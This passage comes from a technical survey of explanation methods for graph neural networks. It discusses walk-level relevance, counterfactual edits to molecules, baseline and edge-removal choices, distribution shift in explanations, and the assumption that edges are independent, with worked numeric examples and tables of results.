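That reasoning fails for graph predictions, because the pooling step collects vectors from every node, so separate parts of the graph can all contribute. In BA-MultiShapes, a synthetic benchmark described in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, a graph belongs to the positive class if it contains exactly two of three patterns: a house, a grid and a wheel. The natural explanation of a positive label is those two patterns, which may lie far apart.

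Suppose the two patterns have five nodes each and the shortest path between them runs through six other nodes. A connected explanation with both patterns needs 16 nodes, six of which serve only to connect the patterns. With a cap of ten nodes, the explainer can return at most one complete pattern, and a graph with only one pattern belongs to the negative class. SubgraphX has a further difficulty if the path is the only link between the patterns, because removing any node on it discards a whole pattern in one step.

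Explainers that score edges separately, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, can return several disconnected pieces, while methods that grow an explanation from a starting node by adding neighbouring edges always return a connected subgraph.

Still, a good reason to favor connected explanations is that people find them easier to read. Yuan and colleagues argue that disconnected nodes are hard to understand and that small connected patterns are often the functional building blocks of a larger graph. In their MUTAG examples, SubgraphX picks out carbon rings, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer include several scattered bonds. A chemist can name a ring and compare it with known toxic groups, but can do much less with three bonds from different parts of a molecule. Ying and colleagues accept the same point for chemistry and suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the explanation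 should be a functional group.

But an explanation that is easier to read isn't necessarily closer to what the network computed. One way to make an explanation both readable and faithful is to search without the restriction and show each piece separately, along with the network's output on each piece alone and on all of them together. If only the combination preserves the label, the network relies on more than one part of the graph, and keeping only the largest piece would have hidden that.

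### Walks as a finer unit than edges

All these restrictions concern which edges an explanation may contain. But even a single edge is a coarse unit, because the network sends messages along it in every round. In the first round an edge carries a node's original features, and in later rounds it carries vectors that include information from more distant nodes. An undirected edge also carries messages in both directions. Deleting the edge removes all these messages at once.

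A small linear network shows what this hides. Three nodes form a chain x–y–t and have the values 3, 1 and 1. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After one round y has the value 5 and t has 2, so after two rounds the target t has 7. This total splits up by the route that each value took, including steps on which it stayed where it was:

| Route to t | Contribution |
|---|---|
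| x → y → t | 3 |
| y → y → t | 1 |
| y → t → t | 1 |
| t → y → t | 1 |
| t → t → t | 1 |

Such a route, with one node for each layer, is called a walk. Deleting the edge between y and t lowers the output from 7 to 1. That drop of 6 combines 3 from x, 2 from y and 1 that started at t and came back. The edge's score therefore doesn't show whether y matters for its own value or because it passes on the value of x, whereas the walks show how much comes from each.

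He and colleagues also study a unit between edges and walks, a separate copy of each edge for every round. In this example, the message from y to t is worth 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. They prove that for linear networks, the gradient with respect to one copy's weight gives exactly the effect of deleting that copy.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extended the idea of scoring walks to nonlinear networks. Their method, GNN-LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. In a GCN, neuron j of node J receives this share of the score of neuron k of node K:

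λ(J,K) · h(j) · w(j,k) / Σ λ · h · w

Here λ is the weight of the edge between the two nodes, h(j) is the activation of neuron j, w(j,k) is the learned weight between neurons j and k, and the sum runs over all inputs of k. In practice the method gives positive weights extra influence, which makes the scores less noisy. To score one walk, the method follows only the shares that go to the next node on that walk.

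Schnake and colleagues justify scoring combinations of edges by looking at how the output depends on the edge weights. In a network with T rounds, ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying every edge weight by s multiplies the output by sᵀ. With three rounds, for example, doubling the weights makes the output eight times as large. They prove that the output of such a network is the sum of contributions from groups of T edges, where the same edge can appear more than once in a group. With bias terms, the contributions may no longer add up to the output.

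Scoring every walk is slow because the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of rounds. An average MUTAG molecule has 20 bonds but roughly 600 walks in a three-round network, and the original method needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2023) estimates that scoring every walk in a four-round network on a simulated epidemic of 1,000 people would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

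Schnake and colleagues had suggested two shortcuts. One scores walks between groups of nodes, then expands the best of them. The other abandons a walk when its partial score becomes small. Xiong and colleagues instead find the highest-scoring walks without listing the rest. The score of a walk between neurons is the product of one factor per step, so the best way to continue from a given neuron doesn't depend on how the walk reached it. An algorithm can therefore compute the best continuation for every neuron, one layer at a time. It uses absolute values because two negative factors would otherwise turn a bad continuation into a good one.

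This search is exact for walks between neurons, but users usually want walks between nodes. Each node has many neurons, so the score of a node-level walk is the sum of the scores of many neuron-level walks. The best continuation then depends on the earlier steps, because two routes to the same node can activate different neurons. Xiong and colleagues approximate the node-level search by averaging over neurons. On the epidemic data, their method finds the top walk in 0.14 seconds and the top 25 in 1.2 seconds. The true chain of infection is among the top five walks about 94 per cent of the time.

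He and colleagues later presented an algorithm that keeps the neurons separate until the last layer, and they describe it as exact for node-level walks. On their own version of the infection task, it recovered 99 per cent of the true paths, while a basic version of the averaging method recovered 91 per cent in about the same time, eight seconds.

FlowX scores the same units, which it calls message flows. It first estimates each flow's contribution by sampling removals, then adjusts the scores by training.

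A short list of top walks can miss evidence spread over many weak walks. The search by Xiong and colleagues also returns only walks that support the prediction, whereas the full GNN-LRP output includes walks that count against it. GNN-LRP's scores divide up the network's output on the intact graph, so in a nonlinear network they need not match the change in output from deleting edges.

### Counterfactuals that add and change structure

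A walk or a subgraph can contain only nodes and edges that are already in the graph. Early counterfactual explainers had the same limitation. CF-GNNExplainer, from 2022, learns a mask over the existing edges to find a small set of deletions that flips the predicted label. In a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, it searches over 20 edges. An explainer that can also add bonds has to cover all 153 pairs of atoms, and more options if it distinguishes single bonds from double ones.

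A search that only deletes edges can't show that an edge's absence mattered, as b's did in the four-edge example. The Benzene dataset has many such cases because its labels indicate whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. Deleting bonds never creates a ring, so if a network has learned the rule perfectly, no deletion can flip a negative prediction.

Newer methods allow more kinds of edits. C2Explainer (2025) and XPlore, the method from *Beyond Edge Deletion*, can add edges and change node features. Both still treat a bond as either present or absent, so they can't turn a single bond into a double one. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) introduces GDCE-I, which can change edges, atom types and bond types.

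GDCE-I uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs. Bechtoldt and Bender train it on the dataset together with the classifier's predictions, so that a user can request a graph of a particular class. To explain a prediction, the method adds noise to the graph and finds the random numbers that would make the model recover the original. It then reuses those numbers but requests the other class. An atom or bond changes only where the effect of the new class outweighs the recorded random number. The method starts with little noise and adds more until the classifier's label flips.

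Bechtoldt and Bender compared several methods on the same classifier for Mutagenicity, a molecular dataset. They also trained a second classifier to check whether each flip depended on quirks of the first:

| Method | Label flipped | Flip confirmed | Confirmed and a valid molecule | Edges changed, relative to original number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² (deletion only) | 62% | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| C2Explainer | 69% | 56% | 0.2% | 139% |
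| XPlore | 92% | 59% | 5% | 39% |
| GDCE-I | 97% | 89% | 74% | 34% |

XPlore can add edges, which helps it flip more labels than CF², but few of its results are possible molecules. A molecule that loses bonds usually passes the validity check, even if it falls into fragments, because it rarely breaks the rules about how many bonds an atom can have. The choice of classifier also affects the ranking. C2Explainer flipped 98 per cent of labels on the classifier from its own paper but only 69 per cent on the shared one.

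On Benzene, three-quarters of GDCE-I's flips add or remove no edges. In one example, the method replaces a nitrogen atom in a ring with carbon, which completes a benzene ring and makes the prediction positive. An explainer that could add or delete any edge but not change an atom would miss this edit.

However, GDCE-I needs a new diffusion model for every dataset. Bechtoldt and Bender also don't expect it to suit synthetic graphs with planted patterns, where staying close to realistic data brings little benefit.

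GDCE-I's edits can also be larger than necessary. On Mutagenicity they amount to about a third of the original number of bonds, and some of them may not have contributed to the flip. A user can check this by undoing the edits one at a time and rerunning the classifier. If removing an added bond restores the original label, the flip depended on that bond, at least in combination with the other edits.

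## Choosing what replaces a removed part

A GNN's first layer multiplies every node's features by learned weights, so each feature needs a number. An explainer that "removes" a feature therefore has to replace it with another number, called the baseline. An explainer can delete an edge from the graph, but the network may then weigh the remaining edges differently. Alternatively, the explainer can keep the edge and change only the message sent along it. These choices affect which parts of the graph look important.

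### Stand-ins for node features

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options for replacing a removed feature. One can retrain the model without the feature, average the model's output over many plausible values of it, or fill in one fixed value, called a baseline. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so retraining would require about a million models, and averaging over 100 values would require about 100 million runs. A baseline requires one run per subset, which is why it is the most common choice.

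Zero is the simplest fixed value. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, use it to find the features that a GNN relies on for each class. Their method builds on Integrated Gradients, which starts with all features at the baseline, raises them gradually to their real values, and credits each feature with its share of the change in output. With a baseline of zero, the score of feature i is

score(i) = x(i) · (average gradient of the output with respect to feature i along the way)

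Sahoo and Mishra consider zero a natural choice for features that record which words a document contains, because 0 means the word is absent. But the formula multiplies by the feature's value, x(i), so an absent word always scores 0. If a network classifies a paper as theoretical because the paper never uses the word "experiment", the score can't show this.

GRAFT's main test doesn't expose the problem. The test added an artificial feature that was 1 for about 95 per cent of the nodes in one class and 5 per cent of the others, then retrained the network. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three for the class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. With the 0s and 1s swapped, the feature would have scored 0 on most nodes of that class, even if the network relied on it just as much.

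Zero can also be an ordinary measurement. If a network flags an account as spam because the account is zero years old, replacing the age with zero changes nothing, so the age looks irrelevant. In a molecule, by contrast, an atom's feature vector usually has a 1 in the position of its element, so a vector of zeros describes an atom of no element, which the network was never trained on.

Muschalik and colleagues instead replace each of a removed node's features with its average over the graph. This keeps the features at a typical level, but it hides whatever all the nodes share. In a ring of six carbon atoms (leaving out hydrogen), the average atom is carbon, so replacing any atom's features has no effect and every atom appears unimportant. In a mixed molecule, the average may be an atom that is two-thirds carbon and one-third oxygen.

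For its feature mask, GNNExplainer draws replacements from the data. Ying and colleagues chose this because masking with zeros can miss important features whose values are close to zero. They replace the features X with

Z + (X − Z) · F

Z is a random draw from observed feature values, and F is 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a removed one. If the draw gives the new account an age of five years, the network's spam score should fall, which shows that age mattered. But the output varies between draws, so the explainer needs many of them. Mixing drawn values with the original ones can also produce an impossible node, such as a five-year-old account with one day of recorded activity.

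All of these replacements keep the node in the graph, so it still counts towards its neighbours' degrees and passes on messages from other nodes. Muschalik and colleagues prefer this to deleting the node, because GNNs adapt to particular kinds of graph, such as molecules, and do poorly on isolated pieces of them.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, including degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero.

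Suppose a node averages three messages, 6, 3 and 0, which gives 3. If we delete the first edge, the node averages the other two messages and gets 1.5. If we suppress the first message, the node still divides by three and gets 1. The same calculation for each edge gives:

| Edge removed | Result after deletion | Result after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The one carrying 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The one carrying 3 | 3 | 2 |
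| The one carrying 0 | 4.5 | 3 |

Deletion makes the edge carrying 3 look irrelevant and shows that the edge carrying 0 holds the average down, whereas suppression gives the edge carrying 3 some credit and makes the edge carrying 0 look irrelevant. Deletion is needed to find out what a network would predict if two people had never been connected. Suppression is the better test of what the information sent along the edge contributed, with the rest of the calculation held fixed.

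Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two interventions give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions:

1. Adding messages of zero never changes the combined message.
2. Removing an edge never changes the coefficients that multiply the remaining messages.

They also assume that the final prediction depends only on the nodes' final vectors. Both interventions start with the same node features. If the same vectors enter a layer, the surviving messages are the same, and the second condition ensures that their coefficients are too. The first condition ensures that the extra zeros under suppression have no effect. So the same vectors leave the layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

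A GIN meets both conditions because it takes a plain sum. The earlier model with edges a, b, c and d also takes a plain sum, so deleting any of its edges gives the same score as suppressing their messages. A plain average violates the first condition, while a GCN's degree weights and a GAT's attention weights violate the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then averages the results violates both, but the effects cancel.

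For layers that add up weighted messages, Di Mauro and colleagues also derive the size of the gap at node v in the first layer:

gap(v) = Σ [ c′(u,v) − c(u,v) ] · ψ(u,v), summed over the surviving edges

Here ψ(u,v) is the message from u to v, c is its coefficient in the original graph, and c′ is its coefficient after deletion. An average of three messages is a sum with coefficients of 1/3, which rise to 1/2 when one edge is deleted. Deleting the edge whose message is 6 gives a gap of (1/2 − 1/3) · 3 + (1/2 − 1/3) · 0 = 0.5, the difference between 1.5 and 1 in the table. The removed message doesn't appear in the formula, so the whole gap comes from reweighting the other messages. A large change in the coefficients can leave a small gap if positive and negative messages cancel. In later layers the messages also differ, so the formula no longer applies.

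### How much the choice matters in trained networks

An explainer removes edges to rank them, and an evaluator then removes the top-ranked edges to test the ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues tested every combination of the two interventions at these two stages, using nine graph datasets and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2, a later version of GAT. For each pairing of dataset and architecture they tested, they trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

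They ranked the edges with Integrated Gradients, this time raising a gate on each edge from 0 to 1. The gate acted before the network computed degree weights or attention for the structural ranking, and on the finished message for the message ranking. They then removed the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of edges from each ranking, once by deletion and once by suppression. They scored each test by the area under the curve of the drop in the predicted class's logit, the raw output that the network converts into a probability.

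The nine GIN combinations served as controls. As the theorem predicts, the two interventions agreed on all of them, with a largest difference of about 0.00001 from rounding. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the classifiers for one dataset, Tox21, from the main comparison because they were barely better than guessing. That left eight GCN combinations and three GATv2 ones, of which the table gives five:

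| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's lead when tested by deletion | Message ranking's lead when tested by suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

A positive sum means that the structural ranking does better relative to the message ranking under deletion than under suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues call this an interaction between construction and evaluation, and found it in 10 of the 11 combinations. Nine of those 10 also showed what they call matched superiority, where both leads are positive and each ranking wins under the intervention that produced it. On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two patterns, the sum is positive but the message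 ranking wins under both tests, so there is an interaction without matched superiority.

The exception, BA-2Motifs, is a synthetic dataset whose graphs each contain either a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes. Its sum was 0.43 for two-layer networks but negative for deeper ones, and the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.56 to 0.06. The result also depends on what counts as one edge, because the main analysis treats the two directions of an undirected edge separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, all 11 combinations showed an interaction and matched superiority. Measuring the change in probability instead of the logit gave the same totals as the main analysis, 10 and nine, but for a slightly different set of combinations.

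The evidence is weaker for GNNExplainer. The version in the PyTorch Geometric library masks messages after normalisation, so it uses suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues compared it with a version that masks edges before normalisation, and found matched superiority in only four of the 11 combinations. When they tested the same PyTorch Geometric ranking with both suppression and deletion, the logit scores clearly differed in seven combinations, with suppression scoring higher in five and deletion in two. They treat these results as exploratory, partly because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often changed the ranking.

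Di Mauro and colleagues also don't claim that either intervention is the correct one, or that a larger drop means a better explanation. Their study covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the data. They settled on the logit as the main measure after discarding an earlier run. Still, the GIN controls make a programming error an unlikely cause of the differences. A fidelity score for a GCN or GAT is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the edges were removed, which output was measured, for which class, and whether one direction or both were removed.

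### Learning the replacement

Even suppression can disturb a network that expects a certain number of messages. In a plain-sum network it is equivalent to deletion, so the total may fall to a level that the network rarely met in training. GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) introduced in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, replaces an unneeded message m with a learned vector b:

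new message = z · m + (1 − z) · b

GraphMask keeps an edge's message when z is 1 and replaces it with b when z is 0. All edges in a layer share the same b. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable on nodes with few. An edge might seem important only because the network counts it when normalising. GraphMask can treat such an edge as superfluous.

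A small network chooses z for each edge in each layer from the vectors of the edge's two nodes and the message between them. Training minimises the number of kept messages while holding the change in the GNN's output within a set tolerance. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train the small network on many examples and then use it to explain new ones, to avoid what they call hindsight bias, where a separate search for each prediction finds a tiny set of edges that happens to give the same answer but doesn't reflect how the GNN reached it.

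One test of this used star-shaped graphs with coloured edges, where the network's task was to determine whether one colour was more common than another. This requires counting both colours, so the reference explanation contains every edge of either colour. But if the first colour is more common, a single edge of that colour on its own gives the same answer.

| Method | Share of returned edges that are correct | Share of reference edges found |
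|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, optimised for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100% |

The two versions of GraphMask differ in how they choose edges, so the jump from 26 to 100 per cent is evidence that training on many graphs helps. It doesn't show that a learned replacement works better than replacing with zero.

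Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, mostly in the first layer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 per cent. GNNExplainer assigned the first layer 4.3 per cent of its total score, but removing that layer's edges lowered accuracy by 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the last layer. GraphMask therefore identified more accurately where the network used the graph.

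A learned replacement can itself supply evidence for the prediction. In the averaging example, setting b to 3 would let GraphMask replace all three messages and still get 3, so the explanation would contain no edges. A single b can't match the average of every graph, but training can set it to what messages usually contribute. GraphMask may then keep only the edges whose messages are unusual. One check is to replace every message with b. If the prediction stays the same, the replacement or the nodes' own features supply enough evidence for it without the original messages.

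### When the network has never seen anything like the fragment

Cutting a graph down can leave a graph very different from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. For example, the NO₂ group has only two bonds, while the average MUTAG molecule has about 20.

Suppose a network scores molecules as follows and calls a positive score mutagenic:

score = 0.1 × (number of atoms) + 1.5 if there is an NO₂ group − 2.5

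A molecule with 18 atoms scores 0.8 with the group and −0.7 without it, so among molecules of this size the group decides the label. But the three-atom group on its own also scores −0.7, so an explainer must add at least eight more atoms to get a sufficient explanation, and any atoms will do. The explanation is accurate about how this network treats fragments, but the extra atoms would mislead a chemist who wants to know why it flags whole molecules.

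In practice, even correct explanations can look strange to a network. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, compared the vectors that trained GCNs computed for original graphs and for their known explanations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.58 on BA-2Motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG. It was 0.96 on Tree-Circles, a synthetic dataset of trees with rings attached, so the size of the shift depends heavily on the data. (Evaluation scores that cut up graphs have the same problem, and some newer ones try to correct for it.)

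Soft masks add another mismatch, because explainers give fractional edge weights to networks trained only on unweighted graphs (*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

Masks also shrink the messages. If a mask keeps three out of ten equally long messages and sets the rest to zero, the average squared length in that layer falls to 30 per cent. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, found that the shrinkage tends to persist or grow through later layers, even when the mask marks the correct explanation. Their remedy is to replace a message with random noise of the same length. For a gate ρ between 0 and 1, the new message is

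√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

where ε has the same length as m but a random direction. The average squared length stays the same for every ρ.

To compare noise with ordinary masking, they kept either the correct edges or equally many random ones, and measured how much the support for the original prediction fell. The two tasks, Rings-Count and Rings-Max, concern the rings in molecules:

| Edges kept | Fall with masking | Fall with noise |
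|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, correct edges | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count, random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, correct edges | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max, random edges | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Luo, Yin and colleagues take the improvement for random edges as evidence that the replacement matters, whatever the quality of the explanation. That seems right, but the table also shows that with noise, random edges preserve the prediction about as well as the correct ones. This test therefore hardly separates good explanations from bad, although masking does separate them on Rings-Max.

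Noise of the right length can also be unrealistic. Many networks apply a ReLU between layers, so their vectors have no negative entries, while random vectors usually have some. In a purely linear calculation, noise also gives the same result on average as suppression. In the averaging example, a random direction for a single number is a random sign, so 6 becomes 6 or −6. The average is then 3 or −1, and the mean of those is 1, the same as with suppression.

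Even so, on eight benchmarks, NICE's explanations matched the reference explanations better than those of nine other methods. On average, it found 8.7 per cent more of the reference edges than the strongest competitor. But NICE also scores edges differently from earlier explainers, so the noise may account for only part of the gain.

### Building realistic graphs around the explanation

Another approach is to put the candidate explanation into a whole graph before running the network. MixupExplainer picks another graph at random, removes that graph's own explanation, and connects the rest to the candidate explanation with a few random edges. It then searches for explanations that keep the original prediction in this mixed graph.

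Zhang and colleagues prove that mixed graphs have the same distribution as real ones if the explanation and the rest of the graph are independent. The proof also assumes that the explainer has already found the correct explanations. Early in training it hasn't, so the borrowed part may still contain an NO₂ group. The random connecting edges can also create impossible bonds.

The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random edge from the reference explanation scores higher than a random edge outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, mixing raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.68 to 0.92, the largest relative gain in the study at 35.5 per cent. On MUTAG it rose only from 0.84 to 0.87, well within the variation between runs, and on the synthetic dataset BA-Shapes it stayed at 0.999. BA-2Motifs suits the method because its creators attached patterns to random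 graphs, so each pattern is nearly independent of the rest of its graph. In real molecules, a chemical group's effect may depend on what it is attached to.

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProxyExplainer, which generates the graph around an explanation instead of borrowing it. One autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) rebuilds the explanation. A variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed version, produces a variation on the rest of the same graph. ProxyExplainer combines the two outputs into a proxy graph and gives it to the target network for a prediction.

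On a combined measure of differences in node degrees, clustering and overall structure, the reference explanations in MUTAG were at a distance of 1.03 from the original graphs, and the proxy graphs at 0.32. Chen and colleagues then compared explainers by AUC, using GCNs as the target networks:

| Dataset | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
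| MUTAG | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Benzene | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On Benzene, mixing made PGExplainer much worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to MixupExplainer's independence assumption, which may not hold for real molecules.

ProxyExplainer can give a wrong explanation credit for evidence that the explanation doesn't contain. Its generator learns to make proxies that resemble the original graph, and the generator's input includes the part that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation omits the NO₂ group, the generator can restore the group from that part, and the network will still predict "mutagenic". Random variation in that part makes this less likely, but too much would make the proxy unrealistic again. ProxyExplainer also treats edges as independent when it generates graphs.

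ProxyExplainer's advantage did not hold up in later tests by Luo, Yin and colleagues, who used GINs. Its AUC was 0.65 on Benzene and 0.66 on Mutagenicity, while plain PGExplainer reached 0.76 and 0.86. ProxyExplainer did better on Indole, a task about a particular ring structure, with 0.76 against 0.64. *D4Explainer* (2023) generates graphs with a diffusion model, using one loss for changing the prediction and another for staying close to the data. It also scored below PGExplainer on Benzene and Mutagenicity. The switch from GCNs to GINs may explain some of the reversal, and both teams were comparing rivals with their own new method. But the results give little reason to assume that a more realistic graph always leads to a more accurate explanation.

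Another option is to leave the fragments as they are and evaluate them with a network that handles them better. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes explainers that train a second GNN on graphs with randomly dropped edges and use it to evaluate candidate explanations. The paper deals with knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between entities, and notes that dropping edges uniformly suits them poorly because explanations there usually lie close to the entities in question. The second network may also rely on different evidence from the original, so an explanation that scores well on it still needs to be checked on the original network, to which the fragments are still unfamiliar.

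## Treating edges as independent

Once an explainer has defined what happens when an edge is removed, it can test any subgraph, but a graph with M edges has 2^M of them. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both replace the choice of one subgraph with a probability distribution over all of them. An optimiser can adjust probabilities gradually, whereas it can change a hard mask only by adding or removing whole edges. But a full distribution needs one probability for each subgraph, which is about 1.07 billion for a graph with 30 edges. Both methods reduce this to 30 numbers, one per edge, by assuming that edges are independent, meaning that whether one edge belongs to the explanation doesn't depend on which others do.

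### One probability per edge

Write θ(e) for the probability that a randomly drawn explanation keeps edge e. Under independence, the probability of drawing the subgraph S is a product with one factor per edge:

P(S) = Π θ(e) over the edges in S × Π (1 − θ(e)) over the edges not in S

If the edges a, b, c and d of the four-edge example have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the chance of drawing {a, b, c} is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.9, or about 0.58.

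Ying and colleagues get this product from a mean-field approximation, a standard technique that replaces a complicated joint distribution with independent parts. Luo and colleagues get it by assuming that the explanation is a Gilbert random graph, a 1959 model in which each possible edge appears independently of the rest. In their version, only the edges of the input graph can appear, and each has its own probability.

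Both methods then seek the probabilities that minimize the expected loss, where the loss measures how far the network's output on the drawn subgraph differs from the original prediction. Computing that expectation exactly would take 2^M runs of the network. GNNExplainer instead runs the network once on a graph weighted by the probabilities, which Jensen's inequality would justify if the network were convex. PGExplainer averages over a few random graphs whose edge weights come from a smoothed version of the yes/no draw.

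### Why independence can still find the best subgraph

Suppose we hold every probability fixed except that of edge e. The expected loss is then

θ(e) · (expected loss with e kept) + (1 − θ(e)) · (expected loss with e dropped)

Because the edges are independent, neither of the two expected losses depends on θ(e), so the expression is linear in θ(e) and reaches its minimum at 0 or 1. We can therefore move θ(e) to one of those values without raising the expected loss, then do the same for each remaining edge. Every probability is then 0 or 1, which describes a single subgraph, and the loss is no higher than at the start. No independent distribution can therefore beat the best single subgraph. The same is true of distributions without the independence assumption, because an average is never lower than the lowest value being averaged.

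A size penalty on the expected number of edges is also linear in each edge's probability, so the argument still holds when the penalty is added. GNNExplainer's entropy penalty strengthens the argument because it pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1.

In the four-edge example the expected score is

θ(a) · θ(b) + θ(c) + θ(d) − θ(c) · θ(d)

Take the loss to be 2 minus the score, and charge 0.3 for each edge. Keeping an edge then pays off only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.3. Starting with every probability at 0.5 and moving one edge at a time gives:

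| Edge moved | Gain in expected score from keeping it | New probability | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0.5 for all | 1.60 |
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| c | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The result is {a, b, c}, one of the two best subgraphs. Moving d before c would have given {a, b, d}.

A different starting point can lead to a worse result. If every probability starts at 0.2, keeping a adds only 0.2 to the expected score, so a's probability goes to 0. Keeping b then adds nothing, so its probability also goes to 0. The pass ends at {c}, with a cost of 1.30. No single change improves on {c}, because a and b raise the score only when both are kept. Ying and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their paper, for some tasks where an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it.

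So the assumption reduces the number of unknowns, but the search is still hard. A method that always found the best probabilities would also find the best subgraph, and the hardness results above imply that no fast method can do that for every network unless P equals NP.

The corner argument also fails when there is a tight limit on the *expected* number of edges. Suppose the limit in the four-edge example is 2.5. The best independent probabilities are then 0.75 for a and b, 1 for one C edge and 0 for the other, with an expected score of 1.56. If the edges could be drawn dependently, the explainer could draw {a, b, c} three-quarters of the time and {c} the rest of the time, which has the same expected size but an expected score of 1.75. Independence lowers the score here because some draws include only one of a and b, which uses part of the limit without raising the score. A cap on the size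 of every drawn subgraph doesn't cause this problem, because whether a draw meets the cap depends only on that draw, so the explainer can include it in the draw's loss.

### Alternatives that a product cannot express

Even where independence finds a best subgraph, it can't describe a choice between several. The four-edge example has two best explanations, and the natural summary is "a and b, plus either c or d". As a distribution, that means drawing {a, b, c} half the time and {a, b, d} half the time. Edges c and d each appear with probability 0.5. If an explainer stores only those two numbers and draws the edges independently, it gets something else:

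| C edges drawn | "Either c or d" | Independent, 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0% | 25% |
| c only | 50% | 25% |
| d only | 50% | 25% |
| both | 0% | 25% |

The expected score falls from 2 to 1.75. The problem is worse for larger patterns. If a molecule has two separate six-bond rings and either is enough for the prediction, giving all 12 bonds a probability of 0.5 produces at least one complete ring in only about 3 per cent of draws.

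A list of edge probabilities is also ambiguous. If two edges each have a probability of 0.5, either one may be enough for the prediction, both may be needed together, or their importance may be uncertain. A chemist would draw different conclusions in each case.

Wang and Shen (2022) explicitly defend the assumption in *GNNInterpreter*. Unlike the explainers discussed so far, their method generates a graph from scratch that a classifier assigns to a chosen class, to show what the network associates with that class in general. They too assume a Gilbert random graph, and they also treat the features of nodes and edges as independent. They concede that this may not always hold, but argue that training takes dependence into account anyway, because the network passes messages across the whole graph and the gradient for one edge's probability therefore depends on the other edges. On this view, independence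 applies only to the final sampling.

The formula for the expected score supports the first half of this argument. Raising θ(c) improves the score at a rate of 1 − θ(d), so it helps less as θ(d) grows, while raising θ(a) helps more as θ(b) grows. Gradients can therefore coordinate the edges well enough to settle on {a, b, c}. But the trained distribution still draws c and d independently, so it can't represent "either c or d". The defence therefore works only for methods that need one good graph, rather than the range of good graphs.

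Wang and Shen's results fit this reading. For both classes of MUTAG, 1,000 generated graphs had an average predicted probability of 1.000 for the intended class. Training took 12 seconds per class, against 128 seconds for XGNN, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to add one edge at a time. But for a synthetic class of lollipop-shaped graphs, the average was 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A distribution concentrated on one graph would give the same probability at every draw, so if all 1,000 graphs came from one learned distribution, some draws must have combined edges that together lowered the predicted probability.

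*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) gives each edge a Beta distribution of weights between 0 and 1 instead of a single probability. The method draws a weight for every edge, runs the network, compares the output with the original and adjusts the distributions. A narrow distribution near 1 then indicates an edge that is reliably important. Sloneker and colleagues report that the method was more faithful than its competitors on five of seven simulated datasets.

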